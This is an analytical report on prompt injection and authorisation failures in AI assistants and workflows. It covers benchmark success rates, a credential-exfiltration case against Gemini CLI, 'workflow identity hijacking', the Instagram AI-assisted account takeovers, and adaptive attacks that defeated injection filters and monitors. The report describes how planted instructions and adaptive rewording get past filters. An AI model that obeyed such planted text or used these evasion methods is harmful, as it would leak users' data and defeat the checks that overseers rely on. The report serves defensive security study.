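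Anthropic published results in its system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
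| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic helped develop this test and came first in it, which is a reason for some caution, although a tenfold gap is hard to explain by the choice of scenarios alone. Attackers who adapt to a particular model may also succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks does.

The number of attempts matters because sending another email costs the attacker almost nothing. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

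`P = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

The published results are lower than this formula predicts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios but succeed quickly in others, so the average hides how weak the defence is in the worst ones. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the last result fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would still be a poor defence against a patient attacker.

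The kind of work matters as much as the model. The same attack on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed all 200 times. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker against Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards, and did much better in a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The result is remarkable, but "solved" is too strong. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of all such scenarios. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

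Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's competition, at 0.5%. Cline's agent also used Opus 4.5, and in a copy of Cline's repository it ran Khan's planted command every time he tried. These results are compatible because the competition averaged over many scenarios and thousands of attempts, most of them bad, while Khan needed only one wording that worked against one prompt and could test his attempts in private. A low average rate is progress, but it gives little protection to a badly designed workflow whose prompt and settings anyone can copy.

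### An authorisation flaw or a weakness of the model

Greshake and colleagues classed prompt injection under machine learning security and robustness. On that reading, the flaw is in the model, which follows instructions in text it should only read, and the fix is a model that doesn't. Surapani and colleagues instead call indirect injection an authorisation bypass. The director authorised the assistant to read the invoice but not to take instructions from it, yet the assistant used the director's authority to follow the planted sentence. On their reading, the flaw is in a system that lets the assistant use that authority to carry out planted instructions on the file store.

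If the robustness reading is right, better training should reduce successful attacks even when permissions stay the same. The 15-attempt rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which supports this. But GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant.

The authorisation reading implies that a better model makes successful attacks rarer but no less damaging, and that limiting the damage requires tighter permissions. A third case comes close to testing this. In *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, Lisichkin (2026) describes an agent that sorted issues for Gemini CLI, Google's programming assistant. Its settings appeared to allow only two tools, one for reading files and one for printing text. He tried to make it read a cloud credential and print it in the public log, but the model lost its place about 900 characters into a token of more than 3,000 characters.

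He then discovered that the software no longer recognised the name of the setting that limited the tools, so the agent could run any command. A single command could now send the whole file to an attacker. For this demonstration, he relaxed the system prompt so that the model would reliably attempt the command. This let him test the faulty setting separately from the model's own resistance, but it also means that the test doesn't show how often the real agent would have complied. The permissions determined whether an attacker got part of a token or a usable credential. Google's fixes also all dealt with permissions. It restricted the tools, hid the credential file from the agent, and narrowed an overly broad cloud role.

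Surapani and colleagues describe what such a fix needs. Every piece of text the model reads should be labelled with its source. Code outside the model should then check whether that source is allowed to prompt the proposed action, however innocent the text looks. An agent that has read untrusted content should lose its permission to write or send until someone authorises it again, and the system should track which inputs influenced each argument of a tool call. Data-flow tracking systems such as CaMeL take a similar approach. In the Agent Development Kit case, a check on the text's source would have refused the trigger comment because its wording came from a stranger's pull request.

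This makes the authorisation reading the better guide for irreversible actions. A failure rate of a few per cent may be tolerable in a summary, but an attacker who can retry will eventually get a payment or a release through. Surapani and colleagues add that the field has no standard benchmark that scores a defence by how much authority an obeyed instruction could reach. A company can therefore look up how often a model follows planted instructions, but it has to work out the possible damage itself.

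But permissions can't stop every injection. Suppose the white type on the invoice is an instruction to describe the bill as already approved. The assistant reads a file and writes a summary, as the director authorised, and makes no forbidden tool call. Greshake and colleagues listed manipulated summaries among the original threats. Against this threat, the company has to rely on the model ignoring the planted line, or on the director opening the invoice.

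## Ordinary requests carried out under someone else's identity

A careful reader might have caught the stranger's invoice, because it contained a sentence that no honest supplier would write. If he just asks for the revenue forecast, nothing in the request looks suspicious, since the chief financial officer sends the same message. The model handles the request correctly and uses the finance director's permissions to send the forecast outside the company.

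On 9 September 2026, Noma Labs, the research team at the security company Noma Security, described this attack and called it "workflow identity hijacking". A few months earlier, hackers had taken over thousands of Instagram accounts by making similarly plain requests to Meta's AI support assistant.

### Noma's support mailbox

In Noma's scenario, an AI workflow answers mail sent to a company's public support address. An attacker emails that address asking for sensitive information, and the workflow replies with material from the finance director's most recent email, according to IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* The attacker needs only a channel that accepts requests without verifying who sent them. Alger (2026) notes in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* that web forms and shared documents can also serve this purpose.

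Rankiteo's *Noma Labs*, a second-hand summary of press coverage, divides the workflow into four steps. Applied to the request for the revenue forecast, they look like this:

1. A message arrives and starts the workflow. Nobody has logged in, so the only sign of who is asking is the sender's address.
2. The model reads the message and turns it into a structured request, such as `{"document": "revenue forecast", "version": "latest"}`.
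3. The workflow fetches the document with a stored credential, which belongs to the finance director.
4. The workflow sends the document to the address the message came from.

The structured request in step 2 has no field identifying the person asking, so the file store couldn't apply a rule about outsiders in step 3, even if it had one.

It's easy to build a workflow like this by accident. A support mailbox has to work when nobody is logged in, so the builder stores a credential for it to use. If the director builds it and tests it with a message of her own, she gets a document she is allowed to read, and the test passes. The fault appears only when someone else writes in. Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust, one of the security executives Alger quotes, says companies connected their workflows to privileged credentials because that was the fastest way to get the workflows running.

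Rankiteo warns that automations with a fixed series of steps can be just as dangerous as agents that choose their own tools. The fixed steps do limit what a stranger can obtain, because a workflow that only looks up forecasts won't send him the payroll. But it will look up the forecast for anyone who asks, and it may have no step at which a model could refuse the request.

### How it differs from prompt injection

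Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma Labs, says that a prompt injection interferes with the model's handling of its instructions. In workflow identity hijacking, by his account, the attacker instead takes advantage of the permissions that the workflow applies when it carries out "a valid request". The request is valid because the workflow exists to answer requests like it, and it would be proper if the chief financial officer had made it.

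GeminiJack, an earlier discovery by Noma, was a weakness in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies. Noma reported it in June 2025 and worked with Google to resolve it by that November. Levi told SC Media that it was a classic indirect prompt injection, and that detecting such attacks requires inspecting every data source that feeds the agent. By contrast, the same inspection of the support mailbox would find only a polite question about a forecast.

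Some attacks combine the two. In the Agent Development Kit case, Lisichkin used planted text to act through the trusted account adk-bot. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) calls the bot's identity the "authorization bridge" between the two agents. Google deleted the workflows in a patch dated 9 June 2026, explaining that they processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. The support mailbox also combines untrusted content with broad credentials, but its workflow takes requests directly from strangers, so the attacker does not need the injection.

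### How much Noma has shown

Noma says it found the risk in a Google product and reported it, and that Google acknowledged the report and confirmed a fix. IT Brew calls the product "Google Workflows", which could mean Workflows, a Google Cloud service that programmers use to chain steps together, or Workspace Studio, where office staff build automations called flows. IT Brew doesn't say what Google changed.

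Noma also sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about a new risk. NHI Mgmt Group's *Agentic security platforms vs identity foundations* summarises WorkOS's comparison of itself with Noma. According to WorkOS, specialised AI security platforms mainly add monitoring and guardrails. Levi's main recommendation is instead an explicit authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action. If WorkOS is right, his advice is more than an advertisement for Noma's product, although WorkOS also has a product to promote.

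The mechanism follows from the four steps, so readers can see that it works without trusting Noma, but it is still unclear how common it is. Smith says most large companies already have the fault in production, but he gives no figures, and everyone Alger quotes works for a security vendor. Neither Alger nor IT Brew describes an attack of this kind on a real company.

The attack is also hardly new. Smith identifies it as the confused deputy problem, known since 1988. His colleague Morey Haber compares it with shared accounts, which made it impossible to tell which employee had asked for what until companies learned to manage them. Noma mostly named an old fault and pointed out that people who build AI workflows are recreating it.

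### Why narrower permissions only partly help

Two weeks before Noma's post, Google described the protections in Workspace Studio in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026). Google's post doesn't mention Noma, so it may be unrelated to Noma's report, but Noma's scenario is a useful test of the protections.

Google gives each flow in Workspace Studio its own identity, with only the permissions its tasks require rather than all of its owner's permissions. A flow that sends mail through Gmail, for example, can't open files in Drive, Google's file store. This would prevent a stranger from using a mail flow to reach the company's files. But in Noma's scenario the information is in the director's email, and a flow that has to read her email to do its job can also read it for the stranger. In the revenue forecast example, the flow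 would likewise need access to the file store to do its job. Narrower permissions reduce what a stranger can ask for, but he can still ask for anything the workflow is supposed to supply.

An administrator can also block the assistant's access to the data. Quinney's example is a rule that keeps Google's Gemini model away from Drive files labelled "Financial". The rule would keep the stranger from getting the forecast through the assistant, but it would block the chief financial officer too. Another setting requires the flow's owner to approve any message to someone outside the company. That would stop the stranger if the owner noticed what she was approving, and it would let the officer's request through.

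A company without these protections might not notice the attack. Smith points out that there is no failed login to investigate, and that every line in the log shows an authorised workflow completing an approved task. Workspace Studio's logs record the flow and the user whose authority it used. In the mailbox example, a log like this would put the director's name beside a disclosure she knew nothing about. Jeremy London of Keeper Security wants companies to record who initiated the request as well as which identity carried it out, what data it reached and why the system allowed it.

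Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio proposes decoys, such as fake email threads between executives that no authorised workflow has reason to open. These might catch an attacker who explores the company's data, but not the stranger who wants one real document, because the workflow fetches it without opening a decoy.

Smith suggests a simple audit that he thinks takes about a week. A company lists all its AI automations, finds the least trusted party who can put content in front of each, and assesses the automation as if that party were hostile. For a support mailbox, that party is anyone with an email address. The company then knows which workflows to fix first, though the audit doesn't fix the fault itself.

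### The Instagram takeovers

Meta built an AI-assisted support tool called High Touch Support for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user can ask it to email a password reset link. It matters where the link goes, because it is a credential that lets anyone who opens it choose a new password without knowing the old one.

Press reports and Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, make it possible to reconstruct the attack:

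1. The attacker chose an account and connected through a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from another place. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* reports that attackers used this to match the account holder's region, presumably to avoid looking suspicious.
2. He asked the assistant to link his own email address to the account, according to SecurityWeek.
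3. The system should have compared this address with the one already on the account and rejected the request. Instead, it sent a reset link to the attacker's address.
4. He opened the link, chose a new password and logged in, provided that the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.

The sources describe the second step differently. In its letter, Meta says only that someone requesting a reset could supply an email address and receive the reset link there, and doesn't mention linking the address to the account. Either way, the attacker proved only that he controlled a mailbox he had chosen himself, which was no evidence that he owned the Instagram account.

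SecurityWeek lists the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant John Bentivegna among the affected account holders. Hackers reportedly sold many prominent accounts on the dark web, and some shared videos of how the attack worked. Intruders could have read private messages and reached linked services, although Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, they had accessed.

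### How many accounts, and for how long

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach affected 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. They list the breach as occurring on 17 April and being discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. Meta disabled the tool on the day of the discovery. It also cancelled the reset links it had generated through the faulty path and required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again to regain access.

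The Decoder and This Week in Security reported that hackers had compromised "at least" 20,225 accounts. But Meta told Nebraska in a letter that its figure of 37 for the state was an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, strangers entered at most 20,225 accounts.

Meta's count is also limited to users without two-factor authentication whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Attackers may have reset other people's passwords without getting in, so they could have tried considerably more accounts.

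It is unclear from the Maine listing whether the total is American or worldwide. Nebraska and Maine together have about 3.4 million people and 67 affected users, and at that rate the whole United States would have fewer than 7,000. The true American figure may be higher, since prominent accounts are probably more common in states such as California and New York. Even so, a large share of the victims may well have been in other countries.

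Early reports conflicted on whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. Meta's letter supports the reports that it did. Meta wrote that the attacker could log in only if the account holder had not enabled two-factor authentication. But Meta doesn't claim in the letter that it prevented the system from sending the link or changing the password, so an owner who had enabled it could still have found that her old password no longer worked.

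### What Meta meant by "functioned as intended"

Meta blamed the missing comparison on a bug in "a separate code path" and wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". Devitt (2026), in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, quotes the same sentence from the letter to Maine. That is an odd description of a recovery tool that gave strangers access to other people's accounts, because for the people affected, the tool included whatever code decided where to send the link.

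The claim is more plausible as a statement about the model. The model was supposed to recognize that the user wanted a reset link, take an email address and pass the request on, while ordinary code was supposed to compare that address with the account's records. Meta's repair plan fits this explanation. Meta promises to fix the check at the entry point to account recovery before relaunching the tool, and doesn't mention retraining the model.

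Meta has an interest in this version, which blames one bug and not its AI. The letter also doesn't describe the model's instructions. If Meta instructed the model to refuse unfamiliar addresses, the model failed too. But the code would still be at fault for sending a password reset link to an address that didn't belong to the account, which it should never do for any caller.

The bug also made the attack reliable. Someone who plants instructions in a document may fail many times before finding wording that the model will follow. According to Meta, the recovery system sent the link whenever someone supplied an unfamiliar address, so attackers had little to work out and could learn the method from a short video. A fault like this is easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow planted text, because a correct comparison rejects the wrong address every time.

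### A tricked chatbot, a prompt injection or a confused deputy

Press accounts of the takeovers used all three descriptions, which the three questions from the background section help to sort out. In the Instagram case, the attacker wrote the request himself. If Meta's explanation is right, the model behaved as intended. The action used Meta's own permission to reset passwords, which covered other people's accounts.

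Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* wrote that hackers had "tricked" the chatbot. The attackers did use deception, implying that they owned the accounts and disguising their location. But a jailbreak gets a model to do something it should refuse, and this assistant was there to help people reset passwords. SecurityWeek's description, that the hackers succeeded "simply by asking", is more accurate. The attack would be closer to a jailbreak if it turned out that the model had instructions to check ownership and the attackers had persuaded it to ignore them.

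The term "prompt injection" fits this attack less well. The attackers wrote to the assistant directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection, and neither Meta's letter nor the press reports describe any text that overrode the developer's instructions. Someone who asks a recovery tool for a reset link is using it for its stated purpose, even if they are lying about who owns the account.

"Confused deputy" is the best of the three labels. The recovery system had authority that the attacker lacked, and used it for him. The cause differed from the one in Hardy's story. His compiler could not specify which of its two authorities to use for a particular write, and fixing that took a new operating system mechanism. Instagram already had the information it needed, the email address on the account, but a bug kept the system from using it properly. The label correctly describes how the authority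 was used, but it makes a missing comparison sound like a deeper design problem.

Noma's scenario fits the confused deputy label without this reservation. Fixing it would take more than repairing a comparison, because somebody would first have to decide who is entitled to what.

### Would a better model have prevented the harm?

One way to find the cause of an attack is to imagine changing one part of the system at a time. The first change is to have the model follow its instructions perfectly. The second is to leave the model as it was but have code outside it check whether the requester is entitled to the result. The Agent Development Kit case serves as a comparison.

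| Case | Would a model that never breaks its rules have prevented the harm? | Would a check of the requester's rights have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noma's support mailbox | No, unless the rules say who may ask and the model can tell who is asking | Yes, if the company knows who is asking and what that person may read |
| Instagram account recovery | No, on Meta's account of the cause | Yes, because the attacker's address was not the one on the account |
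| Google's Agent Development Kit | Yes, because the public agent would not have posted the command | Only if the check traced the command to the stranger, since a check of the posting account had passed |

The Instagram case comes close to testing the second change in practice. People with and without two-factor authentication used the same support tool, and the bug was the same for both. The difference was a further check of the person logging in, made by code outside the assistant. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset the password could get into an account only where that check was missing. (People who turn on two-factor authentication may be more careful in other ways too, but their other habits wouldn't have changed where the reset link went.)

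In Noma's mailbox scenario, whether the model can stop the attack depends on its rules. If the company adds the instruction "Send forecasts only to executives," a model that never breaks its rules will refuse a stranger who writes from his own address. But if he forges the chief financial officer's address, the same model will send him the forecast, having followed the rule as well as it could. One of Levi's suggestions, dropping all email from outside the organisation at the workflow's first step, has a similar limit. It would stop the stranger but still let any employee ask for the director's mail.

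A cautious model could also prevent some harm without a specific rule. A human clerk would probably hesitate before sending a revenue forecast to an unknown address, and a capable model might do the same. But caution is a poor substitute for knowing who is asking. Account recovery exists to help people who can't log in, and some of them have probably lost access to their old mailbox too. A suspicious assistant would turn away many legitimate users, and a good liar might still deceive it.

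The two cases also need different checks. An Instagram account normally has one rightful owner, so the system can allow a password reset once it has established that the requester is that person. Comparing the email address would have been enough to stop this attack. For the support mailbox, the company needs to establish who is asking and also needs a rule about who may read the document. The workflow has to apply that rule before it uses the director's credential.

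## What a filter measures, and why it does not show who authorised an action

A filter, a program that scores text for signs of an attack, is usually the easiest defence to add to an assistant because it runs beside the model and requires no change to it. Most filters are small language models trained on examples of attacks and ordinary messages, but a list of suspicious phrases or a large model prompted to judge the text can also serve as a filter.

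*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) defines such a filter as one that receives a single string of text, x, and returns either a verdict or a score that a threshold turns into a verdict. The filter keeps no record of earlier requests and gets no information about what the model does next. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags by mistake; a stricter threshold raises both.

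An authorisation decision is also a yes or a no, but it has different inputs: A(requester, action, resource, context). The text of the message helps identify the action and the resource, but it doesn't establish who the requester is.

### One sentence from two senders

A company's chief financial officer and a stranger both send the message "Please send me the latest revenue forecast." A filter is a rule f(x), and the input x is the same for both messages, so the result is the same too. The filter either lets the stranger get the forecast or stops the officer from getting it. A larger model, more training or a different threshold can change the result, but it will still be the same for both senders.

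The same reasoning gives the lowest error any such rule can reach. Suppose a share p of the messages with this wording come from people who have no right to the forecast. A rule that passes them all is wrong on a share p, and a rule that blocks them all is wrong on a share 1 − p. A rule could also block at random, with probability q, and its error would then be:

`error = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q`

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. The lowest possible error is therefore min(p, 1 − p).

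A small value of min(p, 1 − p) does not mean that a filter works well. If one such message in a hundred is unauthorised, the filter achieves the lowest possible error rate, 1%, by allowing every message, including all the unauthorised ones. A company that considers a leak a thousand times worse than a wrongful refusal should block the sentence once p exceeds about 0.1%, but then its chief financial officer could never get the forecast by mail.

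Real requests are rarely identical word for word. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a more general result for software that decides what an assistant may do from text alone. Let G be the distribution of what the software reads when a legitimate source wrote a particular record in it, and H the distribution when an attacker wrote that record. If a(G) and a(H) are the probabilities that the software allows the resulting action, then:

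`a(G) − a(H) ≤ TV(G, H)`

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.2, software that allows 95% of genuine requests must also allow at least 75% of forged ones. Some rule always reaches the bound, so nobody can prove a stricter bound. The attacker can reduce the distance by copying the format and typical values of genuine records. If he copies them perfectly, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the record, the software allows genuine and forged requests equally often.

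Alger quotes Ram Varadarajan, who advocates decoys, as saying that classifiers are "structurally blind" to workflow identity hijacking. Varadarajan sells an alternative to filters, but the argument holds without relying on his opinion.

### A day at the support mailbox

Suppose the mailbox receives 10,000 messages a day. Ten contain injections, and another 20 are plainly worded requests from people who aren't entitled to what they ask for. The company's filter catches 95% of injections and flags 1% of everything else. The 20 plain requests read like ordinary mail, so the filter treats them as ordinary mail.

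| Messages | Number | Flagged at 95% recall | Flagged at perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Plain unauthorised requests | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Legitimate messages | 9,970 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

On average, the filter stops about 9.7 of the 30 unauthorised messages and raises about 100 false alarms. A perfect detector of injections would stop only 10.2. Almost all of the remaining harm comes from the plain requests, so the company would gain very little by buying a better filter.

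The company could instead set the filter to block requests for forecasts. If 180 authorised colleagues send the same sentence as the 20 unauthorised people, p is 10%, and the company would have to refuse all 200 requests to stop the 20 unauthorised ones.

### Why evasion is a separate problem

Filters also fail against evasion attacks, in which the attacker rewords an injection until its score falls below the threshold. That is a weakness of a particular filter, and better training may fix it. The stranger's sentence, however, scores below the threshold without any rewording.

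A rough way to tell the two failures apart is to ask what a careful person could work out from the message alone, given unlimited time. She might well spot a disguised instruction to delete a file, but she still wouldn't know whether to grant the request for the forecast.

Fei and colleagues found a similar division when they had leading models summarise text that an attacker had partly written. The models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted data, such as an account number. An instruction addressed to the model looks out of place in a bank record, but a planted account number looks much like any other.

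### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Many developers have tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests show little, because a real attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the text until something works. In October 2025, the researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences.

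Their attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to succeeding, selects the most promising attempts and revises them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- They used the model's internal gradients to find changes that would help.
- They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning.
- They had a language model rewrite earlier attempts, in a search that resembled evolution.
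- They held a competition for people, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They attacked four filters with the automated search and the human competition, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does simulated office and travel tasks with real tool calls. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios, and it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. These are the search results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant's model:

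| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median attempts before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed in 71% of scenarios once the attacker adapted. The filters slowed the attacker down, but hardly enough to matter to a program that can try hundreds of times. The text that got through often resembled routine office instructions. One successful message said that company policy required the assistant to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary file.

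The other kinds of defence did no better. One, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as planted. On Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing how it worked, and in 95% with that knowledge. The planted text told the model to act normally if its task was to write a summary. People and the search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The people collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%.

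These results are for determined attackers with unusually good information, such as the filter's confidence score, which an outsider writing to a support mailbox doesn't get. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked. On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard's failure rate still rose from zero against fixed attacks to 28% against this attacker.

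*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, used the same attack method on other models. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded in 67% of cases without a defence, 53% with PromptGuard 2 and 17% with PIGuard. On Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73%, 67% and 36%. So a filter can stop a large share of attacks even when the attacker adapts, but PIGuard, which stopped the most, also left the assistant unable to do much of its ordinary work.

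### How often filters block harmless text

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured how often 15 filters flag harmless tool outputs. An assistant's filter mostly reads the output of tools, such as calendar records and payment confirmations. Liu therefore replayed the correct tool calls for two sets of benchmark tasks, with no attacker or language model involved, so every output was harmless. The share of outputs flagged ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the filter. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that said only "Password updated."

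If a deployment drops a flagged output or stops to ask a person, one false alarm can spoil a task with several steps. The table gives Liu's results for four of the filters. Liu set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts, which makes recall comparable. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
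|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2% | 69% | 10% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The first two columns of results use each filter's default threshold. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its excellent score there and its poor one on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, which did best on AgentDojo, was trained on inputs like those an agent reads. Liu used only fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would lower the recall figures further. The invented mailbox filter, with 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, is better than any filter Liu tested on AgentDojo, although Horizon-Labs caught every injection in the other set of tasks.

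Filters are especially likely to block harmless messages about security. Shire and Kim trained a filter that scored above 0.98 on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but it blocked about 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. They tried every threshold, and none let any of their three trained filters keep F1 at 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of these prompts. They chose difficult prompts, so filters should block a smaller share of ordinary mail, but a company's security team writes this kind of text.

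Long documents can make filters useless. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine filters on documents for a paper-review task. Three flagged every document, harmless or not, and two flagged none. A company therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on its own mail before relying on a figure like 1%.

### Filters that also read sender data

A filter that receives the sender's details, s, as well as the text can apply a different rule to each sender, so the identical-text argument no longer applies. The lowest error is then min(p, 1 − p) calculated separately for each combination of text and sender. It falls to zero if the sender's details fully separate the entitled people from everyone else.

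This is a real improvement, and even an unverified address would catch a stranger who writes under his own name. But the sender may control s as well. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance:

- Claimed provenance is what a text states about its own origin, such as a signature at the end of an email.
- Role-based provenance is the text's position in the conversation, for instance as a user's message or a tool's output.
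- Authenticated provenance is an origin that something outside the text has established.

An attacker who can write everything the software reads can also write the signature and anything else that marks a trusted source. But he can't forge a message authentication code, which is a tag computed from the text with a secret key he doesn't have. Both the key and the software that checks the tag have to be kept outside the text.

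Sheltron, one of Liu's 15 filters, accepts labels for the role and source of each text, which can help it distinguish a user's words from a tool's output. But role labels don't identify a person. Fei and colleagues point out that a genuine invoice and a forged one can arrive through the same tool. Both would then get the same label, so telling them apart requires authenticating whoever issued the invoice.

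Verifying the sender confirms who made a request, but not whether that person is allowed to make it. A filter could use an employee's past requests to estimate whether she may read the forecast, but if she left the finance department yesterday, those requests would still make today's look normal. A list of who may read the forecast would be right as soon as somebody updated it. With a verified sender and such a list, the company can decide whether to authorise the request without a classifier.

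### Models trained to rank instruction sources

Another reply is to rely on training that teaches the assistant's own model to rank the developer above the user and both above third parties. *The Troy Moment* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2024. The developer trains the model on examples in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one.

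A model can be taught this in several ways. According to Surapani and colleagues, StruQ puts instructions and data in separately marked channels and trains the model to act only on the instruction channel. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores a planted instruction over one that follows it. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) builds the distinction into the network itself. Every piece of text keeps a label of its origin throughout the model's calculations, and the design limits how much text from one source can influence how the model processes text from another.

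Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried, mostly with planted text that imitated the developer's instructions. On AgentDojo, only 2% of fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a later relative of SecAlign, but 96% of adaptive ones did. Training did better in *CounterSteer*, where SecAlign reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on gpt-oss-20b from 67% to 16%, though the attacker had a much smaller budget.

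Newer models resist most human-written attacks, as Gray Swan's competition has shown. But a model may refuse a planted instruction because it looks harmful, not because it came from the wrong source. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by giving the attacker harmless goals. In one of its 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session, and planted text in the booking tool's reply tries to make the assistant record a blood pressure reading. If the assistant complies, it has followed an instruction from the wrong source, even though no harm results.

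The attacker was a group of 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off Google's other defences so that the result would depend on the model alone. As the target, Gemini 4 Argon held out in 87 scenarios over the first 150 attempts, and no weaker Gemini attacker beat it within that limit. With the full limit of 320 attempts, it held out in 66, while the other six models, which included Kimi K3 and three versions of Gemini Flash, held out in between one and ten. These rates probably overstate how often a model would send money to a thief, because the model would then have a second reason to refuse. The rates also show that even the best of these models doesn't reliably rank its sources.

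Perfect ranking would stop the instruction hidden in the stranger's invoice, because the invoice ranks below the finance director, but it wouldn't stop a plain request from the stranger. The stranger's message and the chief financial officer's arrive through the same mailbox and get the same rank, and nothing of higher rank contradicts either of them. The company could rank the officer's messages higher, but the software that assigns the ranks would first have to identify them. *Origin Is All You Need* also assumes that the source of a message has been identified, since the application has to supply the labels that the model uses.

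The officer can't solve this by stating his authority in the message, because the stranger can write the same statement. When an unverified message gives an agent permission to edit a protected test, *The Troy Moment* treats it as an attempt at deception, because the rule protecting the test has not changed.

### Monitors that compare an action with the task

A monitor can also check whether the user's task calls for the action the assistant is about to take, which doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording. If the director asks for a summary of the week's invoices, that task doesn't require the assistant to send a forecast to an outside address, even if an invoice contains a polite request to do so.

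AuthGraph, the system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), works out from the user's request which tool calls the task should need and where their parameters should come from. In one test, the user asks the assistant to check a student account and top it up to $100 if the balance is low. The expected calls include sending money and reading email, because the payment may need a one-time code, but not sending email. When planted text gets the model to try to email an attacker a list of the inbox's contents, AuthGraph blocks the call.

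A simpler monitor uses a language model to make the comparison. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated filter.

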